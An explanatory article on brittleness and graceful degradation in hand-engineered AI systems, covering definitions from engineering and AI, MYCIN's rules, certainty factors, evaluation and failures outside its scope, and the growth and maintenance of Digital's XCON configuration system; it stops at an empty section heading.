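# Brittleness and Graceful Degradation in Hand-Engineered AI Systems

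## What brittleness and graceful degradation mean

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence and in engineering more widely, is a steep loss of performance when conditions depart slightly from those a system's designers planned for, often with no warning in the system's output. Graceful degradation means that performance falls roughly in proportion to the damage or departure, and the system remains useful. For example, an online booking form that expects a date in digits rejects "the Friday after Easter", whereas a clerk would check a calendar or ask for the date.

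In hand-engineered AI systems, people specify the rules, modules and connections instead of having the system learn them from data. These systems have a reputation for failing the way the booking form does. The reputation consists of three claims. The scope claim is that such systems work well in a narrow field and fail just outside it. The coding claim is that small implementation mistakes break them. The damage claim is that they stop abruptly when one component fails, whereas a natural intelligence would carry on with less, as a dog with an injured leg walks on the other three.

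One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false, though people tend to conflate them. A chess program plays only chess, yet it may keep running on a cluster that has lost half its machines. An office suite with many uses may fail to start if one file is missing. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others, and anyone arguing that manual design itself causes brittleness has to establish each one separately.

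### Two definitions of brittleness

An expert system is a program intended to embody a human expert's knowledge and ability in some domain. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) granted that these programs often performed very impressively inside their domains. He called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the uses their developers first had in mind and usually failed to recognise their own limits. He blamed both problems on a lack of common sense, which he had been urging AI researchers to study since 1958.

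His main example, an expert system called MYCIN that advised physicians on bacterial infections, shows the two counts separately. If a user entered a bacterium that its developers had not included, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". Its scope was narrow, but the physician at least learned that the program could not help. For cholera, however, MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic and gave no warning that the patient would probably die before the drug worked.

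Difficulty of extension concerns the developers' labour and failure to recognise limits concerns the output, so neither measures how fast performance falls. *Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, gives an engineering definition that includes steepness. It defines brittle behaviour as a sudden and steep decline in performance as a system's state changes, either because an input exceeds its specified tolerance or because the environment exceeds the operating limits. The paper compares the performance curve of a strong system, which does very well within tolerance and then drops sharply, with that of a weaker system, which never performs as well at its peak but declines gradually once conditions pass the limit.

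The vocabulary comes from materials science. *Stress* is the amount by which a parameter exceeds its tolerance, *hardness* is the level of performance within tolerance, and *ductility* is the level of performance outside it. Brittleness is hardness divided by ductility. Bush and colleagues also distinguish degradation from which a system can recover from degradation that is permanent. They suggest that strength and ductility trade off in systems as they do in metals, where impurities make the material stronger but more brittle. In a system, more efficient but more sensitive components raise performance in the normal range and lower it elsewhere. They support this with an analogy, some small simulations and examples from communications networks, so it is better treated as a hypothesis about AI systems than as a law. They also say that an engineer may raise both strength and ductility at once,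 making the system tougher.

### Performance against distance, performance against damage

Two functions keep the scope claim and the damage claim apart. Let *d* be the distance of a situation from the design scope, the range of inputs and conditions the designers provided for, with *d* = 0 anywhere inside it. Then *P*(*d*) is the system's average performance at that distance. For a brittle system, *P*(*d*) is high at *d* = 0 and falls close to zero a short distance outside the scope. The second function, *Q*(*f*), is the system's performance when a share *f* of its components has failed and the inputs remain within scope. A useful baseline is the straight line *Q*(*f*) = (1 − *f*) × *Q*(0), on which a system that has lost a tenth of its parts loses a tenth of its performance. Researchers measure *Q*(*f*) by ablation, the deliberate removal or disabling of a part to see what the rest can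 still do, which in a brain is called a lesion.

The phrase "graceful degradation" has both uses. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, notes that outside machine learning it concerns systems in which some parts are not working. Within machine learning, it concerns the drop in a model's performance as the data move further from its training distribution.

Both functions are harder to measure than to write down, because measuring them requires a scale for distance from the system's scope. For a network router, engineers can count the packets arriving above its limit, but there is no natural scale for how far a cholera patient is from a patient with meningitis. Without such a scale, "just outside the scope" is partly a judgement, and critics can place the same failure near or far depending on how generous they are.

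The effect of damage depends on which components fail as well as how many. Suppose a system has 100 components, 99 of which do equal shares of the work while the last one controls them all. Losing one worker reduces output by about 1 per cent, but losing the controller stops all output. Averaged over all 100 possible single failures, the system keeps 98 per cent of its performance, which looks graceful and hides the effect of losing the controller. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure, and because of it, a report of *Q*(*f*) should include the worst case as well as the average.

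A coding mistake falls on neither axis. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard vocabulary. A *fault* is the cause of an error, an *error* is a wrong state inside the system, and a *failure* is the point at which the delivered service departs from correct service. In these terms, a coding mistake is a fault introduced during development, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it. A system may thus run for years and then fail while still inside its scope and with every component in working order. To test the coding claim, experimenters have to put small mistakes into working code and count how many matter.

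### A worked example with invented numbers

Bush and colleagues combine the two halves of a performance curve into one expected utility:

Utility = Pr(*x* within *T*) × *H* × *U*(normal) + Pr(*x* outside *T*) × *D* × *U*(outside)

Here *x* is the condition the system encounters, *T* is the range it tolerates, *H* and *D* are its hardness and ductility, and the two *U* terms are the value of its service to the user in each case. Suppose two systems answer questions, every right answer is worth the same, and 80 per cent of the questions fall within scope. All the figures below are invented.

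| | Right inside scope | Right outside scope | Brittleness | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 78% |
| Generalist | 85% | 60% | 1.4 | 80% |

The specialist scores ten points higher than the other system inside the scope but two points lower overall. A test that draws all its questions from the scope would miss this reversal. The ranking also depends on how many questions fall within scope. The two systems tie when five in six do, and the specialist leads by 86.5 to 82.5 when nine in ten do. Brittleness alone therefore does not make a system the worse choice. A low brittleness ratio is not a merit in itself either, since a system that is right 5 per cent of the time everywhere has a ratio of 1.

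The same example can illustrate McCarthy's point about limitations. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, with 80 per cent of questions still in scope, the specialist averages 0.56 per question and the generalist 0.60. If the specialist could detect and decline every question outside its scope, its average would rise to 0.72. Perfect detection is a demanding assumption, but the gain of 0.16 is four times the generalist's original advantage of 0.04, even though the specialist's performance curve falls just as steeply as before. The size of the gain depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong answer.

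### Chains of components, and Marr's principle

Designers often arrange modules in a sequence, each working on the output of the one before. Bush and colleagues assume that a component can do no better than its worst input, so a weak early stage limits everything after it. In one of their simulations, making a middle component more brittle improved its own performance over part of the range but lowered the whole system's performance, because the final component depended on its weakest input. In another simulation, of two components in a row, the system performed best with the more brittle one last. They recommend the opposite order for data networks, because a packet lost early wastes less work than one lost near its destination. The best place for a brittle component therefore depends on whether the designer wants to improve average quality or reduce wasted work.

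The study of vision produced an early rule for such chains. Marr (1975), in *Early Processing of Visual Information*, set out four principles that appeared to govern the design of complex symbolic information-processing systems. He later set two requirements for any serious candidate for an early visual process. The first, least commitment, is that the process should avoid doing what it may later have to undo. The second, graceful degradation, is that poorer data should still yield part of the answer wherever possible. He treated this second requirement as a condition of continuity between stages. If one stage can extract only a rough two-dimensional description from a drawing, the next should be able to turn it into a rough three-dimensional description, whereas a brittle design would produce nothing.

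Marr and Tomaso Poggio had written an algorithm that behaves somewhat this way. It recovers depth from random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns in which small shifts between the two images are the only clue to depth. When dots cover half of each image, it reaches the solution in about fourteen rounds of computation. As the patterns get sparser, it slows down before it fails, and with a self-adjusting threshold it can still solve very sparse ones. People specified every rule, so hand engineering does not rule out graceful degradation along a dimension the designers had in mind. By Marr's own account, nobody had shown the algorithm or its rivals working on natural photographs.

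### Fault tolerance, robustness and safe shutdown

A fault-tolerant system continues to provide correct service when a component fails. Avižienis and colleagues count a degraded mode as a partial failure, because the system still offers only some of the services its users need, so graceful degradation begins where fault tolerance ends. They define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which come from outside the system. The distance function's curve stays flat for some way beyond the normal range if a system is robust, and slopes if it degrades gracefully.

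Engineers usually make a system fault-tolerant through redundancy, which means including several copies of the same component so that one can replace another. This works as long as the copies fail independently. A design error that all the copies share can make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Biologists distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, in which structurally different components can perform the same function. Redundancy can also make a system's eventual failure more abrupt. Avižienis and colleagues warn that when spare components mask each fault, they can hide a gradual loss of protection. The user sees perfect service until the last spare fails, and then the service stops completely.

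Car engineers have had particular trouble defining these terms. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some publications call a system "fail-operational" only if it keeps its full function after a fault, while others also accept a system that keeps a core function until the car reaches a safe state. Their taxonomy separates these cases by whether the system still avoids unreasonable risk, and whether and how well it still provides its function.

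| After the fault | Risk acceptable | Function continues | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | at least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | no | none |
| Fail-unsafe | no | either | irrelevant |

Graceful degradation belongs in the second row. A familiar example is a combustion engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A system in the third row has stopped safely, but it has not degraded gracefully because the user gets nothing further from it. Stopping may still be the right design, since a machine that keeps running with faulty sensors may do more harm than one that halts. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict. Whether halting is safe depends on the surroundings, since an aircraft in flight cannot stop at any moment as a lathe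 can.

The same event can fall in different rows at different levels of a system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors, one of which develops a fault and shuts itself down to zero torque. That motor has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car requires, and fail-degraded if it can supply less, but enough for safe driving. They add that each label holds only for a specific combination of faults, and that one uncovered combination invalidates a label given to the whole system. The scheme also assumes that the designers specified the system sufficiently. It classifies broken parts and does not cover situations the designers left out, which are the subject of the scope claim.

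### How much of a system people engineered

Few systems are purely hand-engineered or purely learned. The classic hand-engineered form is a set of production rules, which are if-then statements that fire when their conditions match the stored facts. Even there the boundary is vague. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that programs represent knowledge explicitly to different degrees. A payroll program embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes, and an autopilot performs at a high level without representing its knowledge explicitly. People wrote all of these, so a system without visible rules is not necessarily learned.

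Learned systems are also partly designed. People choose a neural network's architecture, training data and objective. A language model that carries out tasks usually works inside a scaffold, the hand-written software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and order of steps. Learning does not remove brittleness either. Dymond reports that vision models often give confident but wrong answers on images unlike those they trained on. He also recalls that in the one game AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lost to a world champion, it estimated a high probability of winning until a pivotal move changed the game. McCarthy's complaint about unrecognised limits applies to AlphaGo in that game as well as to MYCIN.

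In a mixed system, a failure counts against hand engineering only if it began in something people specified. Investigators can sometimes find out where it began by changing the scaffold but not the model, or by putting a different model into the same scaffold.

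## MYCIN: a medical expert system outside its field

People wrote all of MYCIN's medical knowledge, so anyone studying its failures can look for what those people specified or left out. A team at Stanford University developed the program in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The team compared MYCIN's advice with that of specialists and tested how much the advice depended on the exact numbers in the rules.

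### From a rule to a prescription

Each production rule in MYCIN joined a list of conditions, called the premise, to a conclusion. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives RULE037 as an example. Its premise is that the organism has not been identified with certainty, is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and is aerobic, meaning it grows in the presence of oxygen. If all four conditions hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

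The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1. A value of +1 means the evidence has established the conclusion, −1 means it has ruled the conclusion out, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced. Certainty factors are not probabilities, and the experts who supplied the rules usually chose them by judgement. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's book on the project, explains that many of them also reflect how harmful it would be to miss a disease. For a burned patient, for example, the rules give extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because its infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics.

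MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for the facts needed to reach it. The goal rule, RULE092, recommended a therapy if some organism required one. To find out whether any did, the program looked up the rules that could settle the question, then the rules that could settle their conditions, and so on. In one of Shortliffe's examples, an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease, and it probably is if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could infer where the sample came from, so the program asked the physician. For laboratory results, it asked first and tried to deduce them only if the physician did not have them.

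Suppose that a physician does not know an organism's identity and that MYCIN needs to determine its family. The physician enters the stain as gram-negative with full certainty, the shape as a rod with a certainty of 8 out of 10, and the organism as aerobic with 6 out of 10. A premise is only as strong as its weakest condition, so RULE037's premise has a strength of 0.6. (Had any of these conditions come out at 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have dropped the rule.) The program then multiplies the strength of the premise by that of the rule:

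0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two certainty factors, *X* and *Y*, as follows:

*Z* = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

With *X* = 0.48 and an invented second value of *Y* = 0.5, the result is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The second rule adds half of the difference between 0.48 and 1, which represents certainty. The order of the two rules does not affect the result.

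The last step was to choose drugs. For each kind of organism, the program had a list of antibiotics, each with the probability that a sample of the organism from Stanford Hospital would be sensitive to it in the laboratory. It screened out drugs unsuitable for the patient, for example because of an allergy, and tried to treat all the likely organisms with as few drugs as possible. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a consultation with the 1978 version about a real 34-year-old man with meningitis. No organisms had shown up under the microscope, so MYCIN inferred four likely ones from clinical evidence and recommended two antibiotics that covered them all, with doses based on his weight.

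MYCIN selected drugs only on the basis of which organisms it held responsible. This restriction matters a good deal for the cholera case.

### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians on ten cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked difficult cases from hospital records, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

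Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on managing meningitis judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
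|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The judges often disagreed with one another, which may help explain why the top score was an acceptance rate of only 65 per cent. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and in all three it prescribed penicillin alone. In one of them, four of the judges had prescribed the same and the other four wanted a second drug as well. In the other two, most judges preferred a combination.

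The study supports the conclusion that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on this kind of case, and much better than the student. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant as a whole, but this does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, who received 50 acceptable ratings out of 80 to MYCIN's 52.

The program could also cope with some missing information. One patient had purpura, a purple rash that pointed to a particular bacterium. Yu and colleagues note that MYCIN would still have recommended treatment for that bacterium if the doctors had overlooked the rash, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid analysis. This is graceful degradation, but limited to a kind of problem the designers had prepared for.

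All ten patients had the disease for which the team had just written rules, so the study measured performance only within the system's design scope and could not show how steeply performance fell outside it.

### Cholera and Legionnaires' disease

In McCarthy's cholera case, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. It left out treatment for the severe diarrhoea, which kills through fluid loss.

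MYCIN failed on Legionella, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, because of how it checked what a physician typed. It compared each answer with a list of expected answers, then with a dictionary of synonyms, and then tried to correct the spelling. If none of this worked, it reported the answer as unrecognised, showed some examples of valid answers and asked again. Legionella was not on the list, so the physician got no help with it but did find out that the program could not handle it. The cholera recommendation, by contrast, looked just like the program's good recommendations, so a physician could not have told from the output that anything was missing.

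The Legionella failure was visible only because the physician already knew the organism's name. If the laboratory had not identified it and the physician had answered "unknown", MYCIN would have weighed the evidence for the 120 organisms on its list and could never have arrived at Legionella. It might have recommended treatment for another organism. If it found none that needed treatment, its goal rule would have made it report that the patient did not require therapy. This is an inference from the program's design, not a reported test, but it suggests that the same gap could produce a visible or hidden failure depending on what the physician typed.

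Both failures came from limits on what the program could represent. According to McCarthy, it could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It also could not represent how long a patient had to live. Its rules went from facts about the patient to a treatment, without any prediction of what the treatment would do. McCarthy points out in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a section of the same lecture, that a user could not ask the program what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient would be ready to go home.

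This omission did little harm within MYCIN's intended scope, because the doctors who supplied the rules had already thought through the effects of the treatments and wrote down only their conclusions. Nobody had done this for cholera, so the program would have had to work out that the patient was losing fluids while the antibiotic killed the bacteria. McCarthy considered representing what people know about concurrent events a major unsolved problem in AI.

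The Legionella gap was easier to fill than the one cholera exposed. For Legionella, the developers needed to add the organism, its properties, the drugs that work against it and some rules for recognising it, all of which fitted the existing format. They could probably have patched the cholera case too. The 1978 program printed "Supportive therapy" beside a virus, so they could attach advice other than an antibiotic to an organism, and a note about replacing fluids would have dealt with cholera. But that note would not have helped with other diseases that kill the patient before an antibiotic can work. To cover those, the program needed concepts of illness, time and death. The Cyc project later tried to write down everyday knowledge of this kind by hand.

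*Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the team's book, similarly distinguishes wrong or missing rules from an incomplete set of concepts, and concedes that the team had no smooth way to correct the latter. It also describes another of McCarthy's tests, in which MYCIN accepted his statement that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient. The developers had written a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, to stop the program from asking foolish questions, but it did not prevent this mistake.

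A critic who was looking for weaknesses ran these individual tests, so they do not show how often MYCIN would have failed on a random sample of patients outside its scope. The scope claim describes cases like the cholera one, so it would not be weakened if a defender objected that nobody had offered MYCIN as an adviser on intestinal infections.

### The physician as the safeguard

One defence of MYCIN is that it only advised physicians, and McCarthy partly accepted this. He thought the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limitations, and that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. Experts disagreed when he asked whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on their own computers. Some thought it would be fine if someone kept the medical knowledge up to date. Others thought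 it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not recognise its own limitations.

The defence works well for cholera, since most doctors would think of the missing treatment, but it is weaker for omissions that only a specialist would notice. Yu and colleagues proposed MYCIN as a resource for physicians with limited experience of particular infections. These physicians would benefit most from the program, but they are also the least able to spot a subtle gap in its advice.

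A MYCIN user could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. These explanations would help a physician catch a bad rule, but not notice a missing one. For cholera, the explanation would have led correctly from the bacterium to a drug that kills it. MYCIN had no rule about fluids to display, so the physician would have had to notice its absence.

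The program also relied on the user for sensible input. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the design assumed a "cooperative and knowledgeable user", and that some medically impossible answers still got through. One question was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", which required the physician and the rule's author to mean the same thing by the word. So the physician supplied judgement before MYCIN applied its rules and also checked the results afterwards.

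No one knows whether this arrangement would have worked in practice. The blinded study judged only the program's prescriptions, not the decisions of physicians who had consulted it. The team had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978. Among other problems, physicians had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, and the computers that could run the program were expensive. The defence is a reasonable argument about how people should use such a system, but it leaves the program just as brittle and relies on users to detect its limits.

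### What happened when the weights were less precise

The evidence from MYCIN gives much less support to the claim that small mistakes break hand-engineered systems. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the program depended on its certainty factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how they reran the ten cases from the blinded evaluation after rounding every rule's certainty factor to coarser scales. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, while the coarsest had only two, so every positive certainty factor had to be 0, 0.5 or 1.

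| Steps between 0 and 1 | Largest possible change to a weight | Cases with different organisms | Cases with different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

(The second column assumes that they rounded each weight to the nearest step.)

MYCIN recommended the same therapy in seven cases out of ten even on the coarsest scale, which in effect disabled many of the weaker rules. That scale rounds 0.2 down to 0, and 0.2 and 0.8 were the two most common values.

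This stability had several causes. The chains of inference were short, and premises often had a strength of 1, so errors had little chance to compound. Most conclusions also came from a single rule, so MYCIN rarely had to combine weights. Above all, a single antibiotic works against many organisms, so a different list of suspected organisms often led to the same prescription. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a teaching note from the University of Texas, adds that the program "plays it safe" by treating for every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2. The account of the experiment describes a slightly different procedure, in which MYCIN cut the ranked list at its largest gap. Under either procedure, MYCIN did not have to choose a single organism, so small differences in weight mattered less.

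The experiment has limits besides the small number of cases. The most common weights, 0.2 and 0.8, lie on both the ten-step and five-step scales, so the rounding in the first two rows of the table did not change them. Rounding also changes all equal weights by the same amount, and it never turns 0.8 into 0.08 or reverses a sign, as a typing mistake might. The result shows that the experts did not need to choose their numbers precisely, but it does not show that MYCIN could tolerate every mistake in a number.

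Small changes in rule strength mattered most near the threshold of 0.2, below which the program treated a conclusion as unknown. Two rules with a strength of 0.1 each combine to give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, which is not enough. If one of them has a strength of 0.12 instead, the total is 0.208 and the conclusion counts. Clancey had raised this problem in 1976, when Victor Yu was giving some new meningitis rules strengths as low as 0.05. The later experiment used meningitis cases, and its results suggest that such effects seldom changed the prescription.

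### Errors in the logic, and missing rules

An error in a weight makes a conclusion somewhat too strong or too weak, but an error in the logic can make the program draw the wrong conclusion or none at all. Clancey and Cooper did not test for logic errors. One rule, for example, prohibits five drugs if the patient has meningitis. If its author had left out one of the drugs or entered the wrong disease, no adjustment of certainty factors elsewhere would have restored the missing prohibition.

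The team did come across a serious error of this kind, in the formula for combining evidence. The early version added up the support for a conclusion, added up the evidence against it, and subtracted one from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives an example in which eight or nine rules bring the support for a conclusion to 0.999 and a single opposing rule has a strength of 0.8. The result was 0.199, just below the threshold, so one piece of contrary evidence could cancel all the rest. This occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect inferences. In about 1977 the team adopted a new formula for two certainty factors of opposite sign:

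*Z* = (*X* + *Y*) ÷ (1 − the smaller of |*X*| and |*Y*|)

In the same example, this gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or 0.995. The old version's answer would have been wrong even if all its weights had been right.

How an author divided up a rule also mattered. Suppose any one of three findings supports a conclusion with a strength of 0.5, and a patient has all three. A single rule that lists them as alternatives gives 0.5, but three separate rules give 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic. The team knew about the discrepancy but doubted it made much difference in practice.

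The developers' main protection against missing rules was overlap. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, so the program could often do without one of them. This is closer to degeneracy than to redundancy, because different evidence supports the same conclusion. However, the program could count related findings twice unless the developers allowed for it. The overlap also did not extend to the whole system. Most conclusions came from a single rule, which protected MYCIN against imprecise weights but often left no second rule to use if that one was wrong or absent.

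During the discussion of Yu's weights in 1976, Jan Aikins, another member of the team, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule about meningitis without making the existing rules perform worse. Aikins suspected that the system was "somewhat fragile in this regard". The 1979 experiment did not answer this question, because it changed the weights of existing rules without adding new ones.

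## XCON and Cyc: writing more rules and more knowledge

Aikins's doubt about adding rules to MYCIN became a practical problem at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. Its expert system XCON grew from about 250 rules in 1979 to 6,200 in 1987. XCON and Cyc are the two main attempts to widen a hand-written system by adding to it. XCON's maintainers added rules about a single job, while Cyc's developers tried to write down the everyday knowledge that people use in all their work.

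### Configuring a computer by rule

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors corrected the orders and drew the diagrams technicians used for assembly. Bobrow and colleagues report that three attempts to automate the work with conventional programming failed, partly because the programmers found it hard to understand how the pieces of their programs interacted.

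John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built a rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON, for one model of computer, the VAX-11/780. A typical machine had about 90 components. McDermott's *The Formative Years* explains that the program held descriptions of these components and the unfinished configuration in a shared store called working memory. In each cycle, an interpreter found all the rules whose conditions matched the contents of working memory and fired one of them. That rule changed the contents, which affected which rules matched in the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

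McDermott found that with enough knowledge the program could choose a correct next step every time. It never had to backtrack, and he never had to write the separate rules he had expected to need for checking proposed placements. The program treated a subtask as finished when no rule for it matched any longer. This made it easy to add knowledge, but if a wrong rule put a component in the wrong place, no later rule checked for the mistake, and people had to find it in the diagrams.

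### Accuracy in the test and in the factory

In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, or about one in every 4,000 steps. Ten involved details too fine for the human editors to work out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the program after every ten orders, so it was improving during the test.

The program did less well in regular use. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16 per cent of orders. Many people at Digital had expected at least 90 per cent of configurations to be correct and were disturbed by the results. McDermott attributed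 the problems to XCON having so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. All these orders were for machines the program was supposed to handle, so its real coverage was narrower than its official scope. An earlier test on 50 orders had not shown how large the gap was.

Later figures are much better. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, XCON configured over 97 per cent of the VAX-11 orders Digital received, according to Bobrow and colleagues. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and savings of 25 million dollars a year. The savings figure is an estimate of unclear origin, but XCON did save Digital money, because customers did not pay until their machines worked and every missing part delayed a payment.

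### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The April 1979 prototype could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder ones that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had three times as many rules, and two thirds of them were for special situations.

AI researchers call the difficulty of getting expertise into a program the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN team's book, traces the observation to DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out chemical structures. DENDRAL's first version had the atomic weight of carbon written into a function, so a programmer had to alter the function to add an element. Putting such knowledge in separate rules removed that obstacle, but people still had to know what to write in them. Digital's experts could seldom list what they knew, but when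 they saw XCON make a mistake, they recognised that something was missing and explained that situation and several related ones. For two subtasks, they swore they had told McDermott everything, so he wrote those as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and his team later replaced the procedures with rules.

| Date | Rules | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
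| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | First rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and missing knowledge |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | The more complicated PDP-11 family |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Further growth |

(The last three figures come from different accounts, which may not have counted the same rules.)

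According to Bobrow and colleagues, nearly half of the rules added by 1986 refined what the program already did, about 35 per cent covered new kinds of machine, and about 15 per cent enlarged the job itself. Some of this last group replaced assumptions that had been harmless at first. XCON originally laid out the cabinets in a straight line, as though every customer's room were indefinitely long, so it could not work out the exact lengths of some cables. Once Digital planned to use the program in its sales offices, where staff knew the customer's actual room, the team wrote about 100 rules for floor layout.

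In another case, XCON worked as intended but was still unhelpful. One of the main reasons for building it was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about one in five. But the factory assembled what it could of an incomplete order while somebody contacted the customer, and it needed a diagram without the added parts. The team made XCON configure such orders a second time, leaving out the components that could not work without the missing ones.

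### How a new rule can break an old one

Rules depend on each other because they all read and change the same working memory, and only one can fire at a time. The interpreter had several ways of choosing among the rules that matched. XCON relied heavily on one that favoured special cases. If one rule matched all the facts that another did and at least one more, the interpreter fired the more specific rule.

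An invented example with three rules shows what can go wrong. A box has two free slots, and the order includes a disk controller and a network card. The program starts with two rules:

- Rule 1: if a disk controller is waiting and slot 1 is free, put the controller in slot 1.
- Rule 2: if a network card is waiting and slot 2 is free, put the card in slot 2.

The rules work in either order. Engineers then discover that the card loses data if a disk controller sits ahead of it, so a maintainer adds another:

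- Rule 3: if a disk controller and a network card are both waiting and slot 1 is free, put the card in slot 1.

All three rules match at the start. Rule 3 takes precedence over Rule 1 because it uses the same two facts and one more. But Rule 3 does not use the fact that slot 2 is free, so the special-case principle cannot rank it against Rule 2. The interpreter has to use some other basis, such as which facts are newest.

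| | Rule 2 fires first | Rule 3 fires first |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | Card in slot 2 | Card in slot 1 |
| Rules that still match | Rule 1 | None |
| Final result | Controller in slot 1, card in slot 2 | Card in slot 1, controller left out |

The first outcome violates the new requirement, and the second leaves out a component that the program used to place correctly. Rule 3 is correct about the hardware and Rule 1 hasn't changed, but Rule 1 depends on slot 1 being free. To account for one new fact about a card, the maintainer has to add Rule 3 and also change two old rules, so that Rule 1 can use slot 2 when slot 1 is full and Rule 2 doesn't fire while a controller still has to be placed.

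The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. There are about 31,000 pairs among 250 rules and about 19 million among 6,200. Most pairs could never interfere, because XCON's developers grouped the rules by subtask. If 6,200 rules fell into 62 equal groups and affected only others in their own group, about 307,000 pairs would remain. The real groups were less isolated, since each subtask worked on the configuration that earlier ones had left in working memory.

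McDermott's experience in 1980 suggests that adding rules doesn't always break something. Some customers ordered many near-identical machines and wanted them configured in ways nobody had planned for. The team wrote about 100 rules that applied when a customer had a special requirement, changed working memory to satisfy it, and then let the ordinary rules continue. The existing rules needed virtually no changes, either then or when the team added the second pass for incomplete orders. At the time, XCON had fewer than 1,000 rules, and the people extending it included those who had just rewritten it. Bobrow and colleagues, describing a program about four times that size, report that maintainers sometimes had to redesign a set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones. They still considered maintenance well worth its high cost.

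### Two rewrites

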